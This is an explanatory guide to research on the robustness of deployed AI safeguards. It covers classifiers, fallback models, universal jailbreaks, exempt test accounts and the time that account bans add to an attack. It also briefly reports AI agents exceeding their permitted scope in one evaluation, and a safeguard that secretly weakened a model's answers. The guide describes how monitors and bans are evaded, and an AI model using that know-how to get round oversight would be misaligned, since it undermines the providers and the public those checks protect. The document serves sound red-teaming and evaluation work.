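# Jailbreak research on deployed AI safeguards: keeping the filters on and protecting the researcher from bans

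## What safeguard-robustness research tests

Safeguard-robustness research tests how well the protections around a released AI model withstand people who try to get past them. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to models that could help a criminal write malicious software or a novice work with a dangerous pathogen. Each company publishes a usage policy that sets out what users may do, and builds technical barriers to enforce it. The barriers and account rules that apply to ordinary users are the model's production safeguards. A robustness researcher acts as a hostile user and records which attempts get past them.

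### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic lists ransomware among the uses that the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, should always block.

An input classifier may check the request first. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks inputs or outputs and blocks prohibited ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explains that developers can train one on labelled conversations to reject malicious prompts before the main model runs. On Fable 5, a weaker model answers flagged requests instead, which is called a fallback. The fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Opus 5 by August.

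Classifiers also block harmless requests, and some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the company blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

If the ransomware request clears the input check, the main model may still refuse it, as developers train it to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which described the model's tests and safeguards when it was released in September, gives refusal rates for the model alone, without the production classifiers. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had a slight advantage because OpenAI's attacker models generated those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

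If the model begins to write the ransomware, an output classifier checks the answer. A guard that wrongly passes a prompt can catch the same exchange once it has the response too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces separate input and output classifiers with a single one that reads the output in the context of the input, because some attacks disguise an output so that it looks harmless by itself. OpenAI adds classifiers that track patterns in Astra's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. When the patterns point to harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

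Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 percent of them without classifiers and more than 95 percent with classifiers added.

Other safeguards work after the user has received the reply. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. It has also described using more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts that real-time classifiers may have missed.

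A provider may respond to what those searches find with account enforcement, which means warning, limiting, suspending or banning a user whose requests it has flagged. OpenAI may start with closer monitoring or stricter blocking, then restrict access to the riskiest capabilities, and in the most worrying cases suspend or ban the account. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts from July to December 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). The figure is old and does not separate researchers from other users.

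### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary widely in severity, and Anthropic classifies them by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which are blocked but probably harmless. One example, according to Anthropic, is the method that Amazon researchers found in June 2026, which led to a temporary suspension of Fable 5. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior and little else.

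A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many prohibited requests. Xander Davies leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that followed the release of GPT-5, he links the importance of universal jailbreaks to harmful processes that take many interactions with a model. Getting a model to produce a single toxic sentence is little evidence that the same technique would work at every stage of making a weapon.

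A "universal" jailbreak is usually one that works throughout a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. Davies's team needed roughly five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological requests its developer had worked hardest to block, and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. A company can therefore accurately report strong safeguards in one domain while users post embarrassing outputs from others.

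A tester needs a fixed list of requests and a rule for what counts as one technique. In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave bounty hunters ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if a single technique drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak. In a public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons, four participants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged only one of the four techniques universal. It called another borderline because the participant had supplied parts of one answer and substantially reworked the prompt for some other questions. How much a prompt can change and still count as the same technique is a matter of judgment, so a study has to state its rule to define what it counted.

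### Safeguards off, safeguards on

Safeguard-robustness research tests whether a model's safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them, so the safeguards must be in place as users encounter them. Tests of dangerous capabilities need the opposite kind of access, without safeguards, because they measure the most a model can do, and a refusal hides what it might have managed.

For OpenAI's release of Astra, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured the model's abilities with the production classifiers off. For some tasks it also used a helpful-only version, one without the usual refusals on biology. That version reached 83 percent of published performance when rebuilding biological AI models from scientific papers. On a test called VCT, SecureBio used the ordinary pre-release version, which scored 57.8 percent with refused questions excluded. Counting refusals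 as wrong answers would make the model look less able than it is.

SecureBio then tested a configuration with safeguards, this time counting refusals. The system refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3 percent of the benign ones. The roughly 17 percent of marked requests that it didn't refuse did not all produce dangerous answers, since SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that responses short of a refusal vary a good deal in risk. A jailbreak study tests how the system performs against someone who keeps adapting, which a refusal rate on a fixed set of requests doesn't measure.

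Mixing up the two configurations can produce a badly wrong number. OpenAI runs a program called Daybreak Blue that gives vetted security defenders looser safeguards. When asked to write code proving that software flaws were exploitable, the same model, Astra, completed 2.4 percent of tasks under default safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its chart of exploit-writing results reflects Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration. Robustness researchers have to worry that an attack that succeeds against the bare model may fail against the deployed system because a classifier would stop it.

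### Why the tester looks like an attacker

A researcher has to trigger a safeguard repeatedly to learn how often it fails. In its 2025 bounty, Anthropic counted participants as active only if they had made at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The company also wrote that in a real deployment it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and investigate them more carefully. The behavior that made someone an active participant in the bounty could therefore draw suspicion on an ordinary account.

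Researchers and attackers are hard to tell apart from their traffic, because both send prohibited requests, change their approach after a block and try again. A stated research purpose is limited evidence, because anyone can type it. Anthropic warns that sophisticated malicious actors already make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research.

Providers also have a sound reason to act against repeated attempts to get past their safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so at Fable 5's launch it aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. That plan depends on somebody noticing repeated attempts and stopping them. On biological weapons, OpenAI similarly worries less about a single response that slips past one layer of safeguards than about persistent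 probing, since a real attacker would probably need tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make such probing harder. A provider that let anybody probe without consequence would give up one of its defenses. Anthropic accordingly lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the grounds for a ban.

OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that it may catch valuable defensive work. Companies usually address this by loosening safeguards for people they have vetted. OpenAI may prompt a flagged user to apply for one of its trusted access programs, and Anthropic invites security professionals to request adjusted access through its Cyber Verification Program. Looser safeguards help defenders who need the model's answers, but not robustness researchers, who need the safeguards in place to study them.

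Enforcement can skew test results well before an account is banned. Astra runs with a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. A tester OpenAI has flagged may keep collecting data without realizing that the results now describe a configuration most users never see.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) urged companies to adopt two protections that would address the conflict. One is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to improve safety or security and takes care to avoid harm. It removes the fear of a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service, but by itself it doesn't stop the provider from closing the researcher's account.

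A technical safe harbor protects good-faith research from account suspension and similar enforcement. This lets researchers finish their studies, but the provider needs a way to tell them from people who only claim to be researchers.

### Who does the work

Inside the companies, this work is done by red teams, groups that attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They have resources that no outsider has. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it produces before it answers) and the internal policies behind the safeguards. One measured portion of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

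Government institutes, mainly UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, test safeguards by agreement with the developers. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff attack the safeguards for a total of thousands of hours. UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial window, but by the end of June 2026 nobody had found a complete one. Earlier, at the time of Davies's talk, the UK team had broken every model it had tried, though the work was already getting harder. One model took the team ten minutes to break, and another, six months later, took more than seven hours.

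Companies also hire outside evaluators. Four private red-teaming organizations attacked Astra through a special testing connection that gave them feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required both a gain against its policies and a model still capable of the harmful task.

Bounty hunters are outsiders who work under the published terms of a bug bounty, a program that authorizes them to look for specific kinds of flaws and pays for valid reports. Some researchers at technology companies also test rivals' models, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

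Academics and independent testers pick their own questions and can publish findings that a company would rather not see. Many work through ordinary accounts, where they can't easily tell whether an input filter, the model or the user interface stopped a request. Longpre and colleagues point out that researchers often use the same accounts for their other AI work, so a ban can disrupt far more than the study that provoked it.

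## Deciding which safeguards must stay on

Before the first trial, a researcher has to specify the model version, the product used to reach it, the state of the account and the safeguards that are running. Naming only "GPT-5.6" is too loose, because GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, that don't all have the same protections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), only Sol and Terra run with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations. A technique that works on Luna may fail on Sol for that reason alone.

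The right target depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

| Research question | What must stay on | What the tester may switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Can an ordinary user get prohibited help? | Everything that user meets: refusals, classifiers, monitoring, account rules and any fallback | Nothing |
| Which layer stopped the request? | Every layer, with a record of what each one decided | One layer at a time, in comparison runs |
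| Did a repair work? | The complete final configuration, repair included | Only the repair, and only in the "before" run |
| How would the bare model behave? | The model's trained refusals, if the study is about them | Classifiers and filters; also the refusals, if the study is about capability |

A provider may agree to spare a tester's account from bans, but that also removes a safeguard, and the tester should report it.

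### What an ordinary user can get

A researcher who wants to know what the public can extract from a model needs to test the whole product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that before the April release, expert red-teamers made the model itself fail on dangerous biology requests after sustained effort. A separate classifier recognized the high-priority jailbreaks, and the launch configuration blocked all the severe ones that OpenAI had verified. A study of the model alone would have counted those blocked jailbreaks as successes.

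For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio measured Sol's biological abilities with OpenAI's content filters disabled. It tested the safeguards separately, after OpenAI had released Sol to a limited set of trusted organizations, using a collection of benign, high-risk, and dual-use prompts called BioTIER. Answers to the dual-use prompts could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Sol refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99 percent of the benign ones. The best systems refuse more than 90 percent of the high-risk prompts by combining trained refusals with system-level filters. OpenAI released Sol to the general public only later, so the public version's safeguards may have differed somewhat from those SecureBio tested.

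### Which layer stopped the request

To explain a result, a researcher needs to know whether a filter or the model itself declined the request. For example, if a company adds a classifier but doesn't change the model, a lower jailbreak rate isn't evidence of better refusal training.

In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, assigns the content to a category in a list of threats and blocks the high-risk categories. The main model may also refuse by itself. For the outside red teams, OpenAI built a version of its API, the programming interface through which software sends requests to a model. This version kept every safeguard on and behaved like the product, but it also showed testers each classifier's label in real time and the safety reasoner's chain of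 thought, so they knew which safeguard had acted.

OpenAI gave testers the labels so they could probe weak points more systematically than ordinary access allows, but real attackers don't see the labels. A team that needs five hours to find a jailbreak with labels would probably need longer without them, and nobody knows how much longer.

Researchers with ordinary API access have less information, but they do have some. The programmer Simon Willison relayed an announcement from Anthropic that the API would return a reason whenever Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request. According to a developer guide by the vendor WaveSpeed, the blocked request returns HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success, with "refusal" as the reason that generation stopped. A script that checks only for error codes will record the block as an answer, which could ruin a dataset. Despite its name, the "refusal"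 label marks a classifier's decision rather than the model's own trained refusal. If a response declines the request in words and carries no such label, the refusal more likely came from the model.

The other way to identify a layer is to remove it and repeat the attack. OpenAI did this with the best universal jailbreak its automated red-teaming had found against Sol. It ran the attack on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps, and counted the tasks the attacker completed.

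| Configuration | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak, for comparison | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, before the additional safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after the additional safeguards | 0% |

The first two figures are nearly equal, so the jailbreak hardly damaged the model's skill. Some jailbreaks do damage it, and an attacker gains little from a model that complies but can no longer do the work. The drop from 83 to 10 percent measures the combined effect of blocking by the first classifier, the safety reasoner and the activation classifiers. Separating their effects would take further runs with each one removed.

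Removing a layer may also reduce detection by less than that layer's own score suggests. On a difficult set of high-risk cybersecurity examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 74.9 percent at the prompt, 79.8 percent in the generated text and 80.6 percent overall. The overall figure is only 0.8 points higher than the one for generated text, which suggests that the two checks mostly catch the same examples.

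### Whether a repair worked

A repair test needs to run the original attack before and after the change, with everything else kept the same. When Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5, it found that the classifier blocked that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A tester who sends only the attack will miss these false positives, so a repair test should include benign requests too.

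Blocking a known jailbreak is weak evidence that safeguards will block the next one. The 0 percent result in OpenAI's CyberGym test applies to a single jailbreak. UK AISI tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them between rounds. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

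After a repair, testers should therefore rerun the old attacks and search for new ones. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI did both for Astra, replaying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then running new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

### The GPT-5.5 test

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 shows how a repair can go untested even when everybody involved wants to test it. The institute had two jobs before the release. One was to measure how well the model could hack, for which OpenAI supplied a version representative of the launch model and another with reduced refusals. GPT-5.5 proved capable enough for its safeguards to matter. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

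The other job was to attack those safeguards, using a set of malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI provided. In six hours of expert red-teaming, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited content on every request, including in tasks where the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI to test had a configuration problem, so UK AISI couldn't verify whether the final configuration worked.

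The test showed that skilled attackers could defeat the safeguards as they stood before the updates, but not whether the same jailbreak would have worked on the product OpenAI launched. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified severe jailbreak from its separate campaigns with external red-teamers, but different testers developed those jailbreaks.

The six hours were spent inventing the technique, which somebody else could reuse in minutes if it leaked. OpenAI also chose the requests, so "every one of them" means every request on its list, and it doesn't state how long that list is.

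OpenAI places the safeguard misconfiguration in the version provided to UK AISI, in which case the public product may have been unaffected. The Decoder's news report *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places it in the deployed version, which would mean ordinary users may have encountered it too. OpenAI's account is more direct and deserves more weight, though OpenAI also has a reputation to protect.

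A tester can guard against some of this by running a short acceptance check before the real work starts. The tester could send a few requests that the final safeguards should certainly block and a few that they should allow, and ask the developer to confirm in writing which settings are active. This wouldn't catch every fault, but it might catch one while there is still time to ask for another copy.

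### How the bare model would behave

Testers can answer some questions only by removing a model's outer protections. OpenAI reports that UK AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity classifiers to measure the model's underlying capability in an evaluation that started on July 25, 2026. The institute also gave the AI agents live internet access. It later identified 19 events in which agents from OpenAI and another lab went beyond the permitted scope. Two of those events involved Sol. Whether or not the classifiers would have prevented these events, a tester who switches safeguards off needs another way to contain the model.

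Switching off the filters still leaves the refusals that developers train into the model. With the content filters disabled, SecureBio asked Sol to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening DNA suppliers use. A helpful-only variant found a known but impractical method on most attempts, but the launch candidate refused outright, presumably because of its training, so the test didn't show what it could do.

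Developers also test models without safeguards to see whether the training worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results for a faster model in the same family. OpenAI ran its content evaluations on what it calls the base model, "without system-level safeguards". The share of answers that stayed within policy fell from 0.857 for the previous Instant model to 0.806 on disallowed sexual content, and from 0.867 to 0.703 on gore. Both declines were statistically significant.

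These scores are good evidence that the model's own behavior got worse on those prompts. They don't measure how often users receive such content, because OpenAI built the test from cases that its earlier models handled badly and because the product has further safeguards. For sexual content, OpenAI adds a system-level measure meant to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users. For gore, it mentions an extra restriction only for users it believes may be under 18, so adults may well encounter the weaker behavior directly. A high score would show that the model usually declines such requests without other safeguards, which is useful if a filter fails, but it wouldn't show that the whole system withstands an attacker.

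### When the target isn't the public product

Even a researcher who means to test the public product can end up testing something else, partly because one model name can cover more than one version. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's report on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the versions by month, but a paper that gives only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" could be referring to either.

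A model can change a lot between updates without changing its name. In the same report, the original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.604 on gore, its May update 0.797 and its June update 0.827. OpenAI warns that scores from different reports aren't directly comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change. It gave the original model 0.827 on hateful content in May, but in August what appears to be the same version scored 1.000 in the same evaluation category.

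The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, is also part of the target. For the August models, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest setting, where most use happens, and capability at the highest. Paying ChatGPT users can change the setting with a slider, and a safety score from the lowest setting doesn't establish how safe the model is at higher ones.

Many researchers prefer the API to the app because they can automate it, but the two may treat the same request differently. OpenAI's thresholds for account enforcement vary by product. When a classifier blocks a Fable 5 request in Anthropic's app, the user gets a notice and the fallback model's answer. Through the API, according to WaveSpeed, the developer receives the refusal label and chooses among three ways to retry the request on Opus 4.8. The same attack could therefore produce an answer in the app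 but no answer through the API. Researchers who test only through the API can draw sound conclusions about it, but they need at least some trials in the app to support a claim about the app.

#### Fable 5's fallback

The fallback complicates measurement because the model that answers may not be the one under test. Suppose a researcher sends 100 prohibited requests to Fable 5. The classifiers divert 90 of them to Opus 4.8, which gives harmful answers to 18. Fable 5 handles the other ten and gives harmful answers to two. A researcher who overlooks the fallback will report that Fable 5 failed 20 times, when it failed twice. The study has to report both numbers, because an ordinary user could still get harmful answers to 20 percent of the requests.

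Testers can also make the opposite error. If a classifier diverts a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 politely declines it, a careless tester will credit the refusal to Fable 5's training.

A researcher can't tell which model wrote an answer from its quality. Anthropic examined the Amazon findings and found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit demonstration. To know which model answered, the researcher has to save the notice or the API's label for each turn.

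According to Anthropic's launch documents, one of Fable 5's safeguards would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user. After what Willison called a huge outcry, Anthropic apologized and replaced this with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested such requests before the change may have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the model's best work.

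Fallbacks are common enough to affect a whole study. On a help page, Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and lists a large fraction of dual-use biology questions among the requests that may fall back. Since Anthropic changed the fallback model during the summer, a biology study from those months could contain answers from Fable 5 and two different fallback models, all labeled "Fable 5".

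#### Silent updates and stand-ins

Safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on August 6, 2026, according to its help page, and OpenAI fixes reported jailbreaks during deployment. If a technique works on Monday and fails on Thursday, the cause may be a new classifier or just chance. Repeating a small fixed set of requests at the start and end of each session helps to tell which. A sudden shift in those results suggests that the safeguards have changed, though steady results don't rule out a change.

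An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids silent updates and account bans, but it is a poor substitute for a commercial product because it lacks the provider's monitoring and account rules. Such models are also easier to compromise than closed systems, by a factor of about 15 according to a talk Davies gave in December 2025. Choosing an equally capable model doesn't solve the problem, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance in the same talk (an R² of 0.097). Open-weight models are useful for debugging scripts and trying out grading rules, but the attack success rate has to be measured on the product itself.

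### What to record for every trial

Most of these mistakes are recoverable if the researcher kept the right details. For each trial, the log should contain:

- the date, time and time zone, so that the researcher can match the trial to later news of an update
- the full model name and version, including the release month where the provider uses one
- the product or API, with the reasoning setting, any system instructions and any tools the model could use
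- the type of account, any age setting or trusted access, any warnings so far, and any exemption from enforcement
- the safeguards that were on and off, and how the researcher knows
- the complete conversation, the technique in use and the number of earlier attempts
- the raw response, with its status code, stop reason and any notice on the screen
- the model that answered each turn, and whether a fallback occurred
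- the layer that stopped the request and the evidence for that, or "unknown"
- the grade, and the version of the grading rules behind it
- the result of the most recent run of the fixed control requests

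## Handling account bans during a test

Banning a researcher partway through a jailbreak study stops the study. The ban is also a result, because the provider would ban a criminal who sent the same requests. If the provider agrees to switch bans off, the researcher can finish, but the results then apply to a system with one safeguard missing.

Bans work mainly by slowing attackers down. Someone who loses an account can open another, but *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that this requires repeated setup and different payment or verification methods. Frequent account switching may also create unusual patterns that the provider can detect. To judge bans as a safeguard, a researcher has to estimate how much delay they add, which isn't possible if the study ends at the first ban.

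Researchers can face consequences beyond losing an account. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, biological misuse can lead to suspension, further investigation of the user and, in egregious cases, a report to law enforcement.

### Five ways to run the test

#### Leave ordinary enforcement on

The simplest approach is to use a normal account and accept any penalties. The researcher then gets the same warnings, limits and suspensions as an ordinary user, at the same points. This adds almost no expense for the provider and creates no new loophole.

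The drawback of enforcing bans during a test is lost data. If the provider suspends the account after 40 failed attempts, the researcher knows only that 40 attempts weren't enough, and the 41st might have worked. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) add in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that constant bans leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more volatile. The testers who push hardest also get banned soonest, so a team that pools its results may get most of its data from its more timid members.

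A banned researcher who opens a second account to continue the test looks to the provider like an attacker evading a ban. Researchers should state in the study plan whether the first ban ends the run.

#### Record the flags without acting on them

During the test, the provider's enforcement system runs as usual, but it only logs when it would have warned, suspended or banned the tester. In the version that Clymer and colleagues describe, testers learn when they would have lost the account, and the developer adds time to their score. The added time gives testers a reason to be as careful as an attacker who could lose real accounts.

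A single run can then measure the filters and count the bans they would have caused. Measuring how long an attacker would need to get a new account takes a separate test. The run may also miss human decisions. OpenAI sends some flagged accounts to manual review, and a log of automatic thresholds won't include the reviewers' decisions unless they also review the test account.

The provider's software has to separate the decision to ban an account from the ban itself, and the provider may have to pay for reviewers' time. The main risk is that a dishonest tester uses the warnings to learn how much suspicious activity triggers a ban. Attackers can also learn this from real bans, but they lose an account each time.

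#### Exempt particular accounts or an organization's key

It's simpler to mark certain accounts as immune from suspension, or to exempt an organization's API key. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that the institute developed and ran on exempt accounts. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210 and 800,000 queries.

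UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably have gotten standard accounts banned. The exemption therefore helped the institute find a weakness that bans might have kept it from finding. But the two prices make the attack look easier than it is, since they leave out months of research and development and the cost of replacing banned accounts.

An exempt key is also worth stealing, and its legitimate holders may use it for other work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts only queries from participants in Anthropic's bounty program whose classifier refusal rate exceeded 5 percent, to leave out people who might have been using the program for something other than red-teaming. This rule doesn't prevent misuse, and it could exclude a skilled attacker whom the classifiers rarely blocked. Named holders, an expiry date and a spending cap would limit the damage, though they would add some administrative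 work for the provider.

An exemption for a whole organization may be broader than the study needs. OpenAI lets API customers attach a "safety identifier" for each end user to their requests, so that it can act against one user without affecting the others. A laboratory that gave each tester an identifier might prevent one tester's ban from shutting out everyone else, though OpenAI describes the identifier as a tool for businesses with many end users, not for research teams.

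#### Build a separate test platform

The provider can also give testers a copy of the system, which they can attack as often as the provider permits without risking the accounts they use for other work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a custom API to mirror the product. Four private red-teaming organizations had access to it for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026.

Testers learn little about enforcement this way because they have no ordinary account to lose. Their findings about the filters may also be wrong if the copy differs from the product, as UK AISI's misconfigured version of GPT-5.5 may have. This arrangement is probably the most expensive, since the provider has to build the platform and update it whenever the product changes.

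Someone with access could rehearse an attack in private, with feedback from each safeguard, and then use it on the public product in only a few attempts. Providers can reduce that risk by choosing testers carefully and collecting records of what they did. OpenAI asks its testers for their attack records so it can reproduce and fix what they find.

#### Reinstate the researcher after a review

In this arrangement, the researcher tests under ordinary rules, and the provider restores the account after a ban if a reviewer accepts that the work was genuine. The researcher can record the real ban and then continue the study. The researcher might wait two weeks for a decision, but that delay doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to open a new account, so it doesn't belong in the attack time.

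Each appeal takes a reviewer's time, and an attacker could invent a university affiliation to win one. A study plan filed with the provider before testing is harder to fake than an explanation written after the ban. Even so, the researcher can't count on winning the appeal, which is one reason Longpre and colleagues proposed a technical safe harbor.

After restoring an account, the provider may still treat the user as high risk because of the account's history. Tests run after the ban may then face stricter safeguards than those run before it.

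### What OpenAI switched off for the UK institute

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is one of the clearest public accounts of a test with enforcement suspended. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The work continued through both releases that summer, and the OpenAI and UK AISI teams met about once a week.

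OpenAI disabled its account-banning system for UK AISI, along with some mitigations and enforcement during the tests, so that the institute could probe individual parts of the system. It also gave UK AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would have none of this access.

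UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to fix how it had implemented enforcement, so the test improved the ban system even though bans were switched off. UK AISI also found configurations in which malicious inputs or outputs could pass without triggering moderation. Such a flaw weakens bans as well as moderation, because a provider that bans accounts based on flags has no reason to ban an account that was never flagged.

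By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks that evaded the full moderation system, and it set off many flags while developing them. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would likely flag anyone who tried to develop such an attack, and that a ban would eventually follow.

That conclusion is plausible, and UK AISI later wrote something similar about its automated attack, but it is still a prediction because the bans were off. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags the attacks raised or how many would have led to a ban, so readers can't work out how many accounts an attacker would have needed.

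In July 2025, CAISI, the American institute in the collaboration, looked for security flaws that could let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session and impersonate the user on other websites. It combined two new vulnerabilities with an attack on the agent itself and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day. OpenAI doesn't mention suspending bans for this work, and bans matter less here because the test concerned harm to users rather than prohibited requests from them.

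Anthropic described a similar arrangement on the same day in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic says it gave both institutes versions of its systems ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with direct access to classifier scores. It doesn't say how it handled account bans, so the paper is useful mainly as an example of testing filters in stages.

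### What bans add to an attack: an invented example

Suppose a tester on an account exempt from bans triggers 2,000 blocks over 10 hours before finding a universal jailbreak, and the provider would normally suspend an account after 20 blocks. An attacker without the exemption would need 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 accounts. If each account takes two hours to set up, that adds 200 hours, for a total of 210.

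The general formula is:

total time = attack time + (blocks ÷ blocks allowed per account) × time per account

All of these numbers are invented, and the total is sensitive to each of them.

| Invented case | Accounts needed | Time spent on accounts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 200 hours | 210 hours |
| A new account takes 10 minutes | 100 | about 17 hours | about 27 hours |
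| The provider suspends after 200 blocks | 10 | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| A careful attacker takes 20 hours but triggers only 200 blocks | 10 | 20 hours | 40 hours |

The last row is the hardest to estimate from a test. The 2,000 blocks came from someone who had no reason to avoid them. A real attacker might practice on another model first, or stop to think after each block, and lose far fewer accounts. But a provider that notices the same payment details on several accounts may suspend the later ones sooner, which would raise the total.

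A report should give both the 10 hours it takes to develop the jailbreak without bans and the 210 hours it takes with them. Readers who saw only the lower figure would conclude that an ordinary user could develop the jailbreak in a day or two. If the report gave only the higher figure, they wouldn't know that bans account for 95 percent of the delay, and that most of the protection would disappear if someone found a quick way to open accounts.

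The combined figure can also hide improvements to the filters. If a better classifier doubles the attack time from 10 hours to 20 without changing the number of blocks, the total rises from 210 hours to 220, an increase of about 5 percent that would be easy to miss.

Both figures are for inventing a jailbreak. Someone who obtains a finished one might trigger five blocks and never lose an account. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says that when his team broke one model in ten minutes, it used a public attack it already knew. Bans offer little protection against such an attack unless the provider also detects when it succeeds.

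The same calculation can be applied to UK AISI's automated attack, which sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifiers and cost about $330 on exempt accounts. If only one in ten queries had raised a flag, a limit of 20 flags per account would have used up 3,300 accounts. At two hours each, setting them up would have taken 6,600 hours. The flag rate, limit and setup time are assumptions, but even with much lower values, accounts would be the main expense.

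Researchers should publish the number of blocks and their assumptions about accounts, so that others can redo the calculation. Providers may keep the suspension threshold secret, since attackers who knew it could stay just below it. In that case, the researcher can give totals for several plausible thresholds.

### How a safety case counts the delay

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote theirs for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Bans are one of the barriers in the argument. The developer temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user and bans the account if the requests continue. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to return under a new name.

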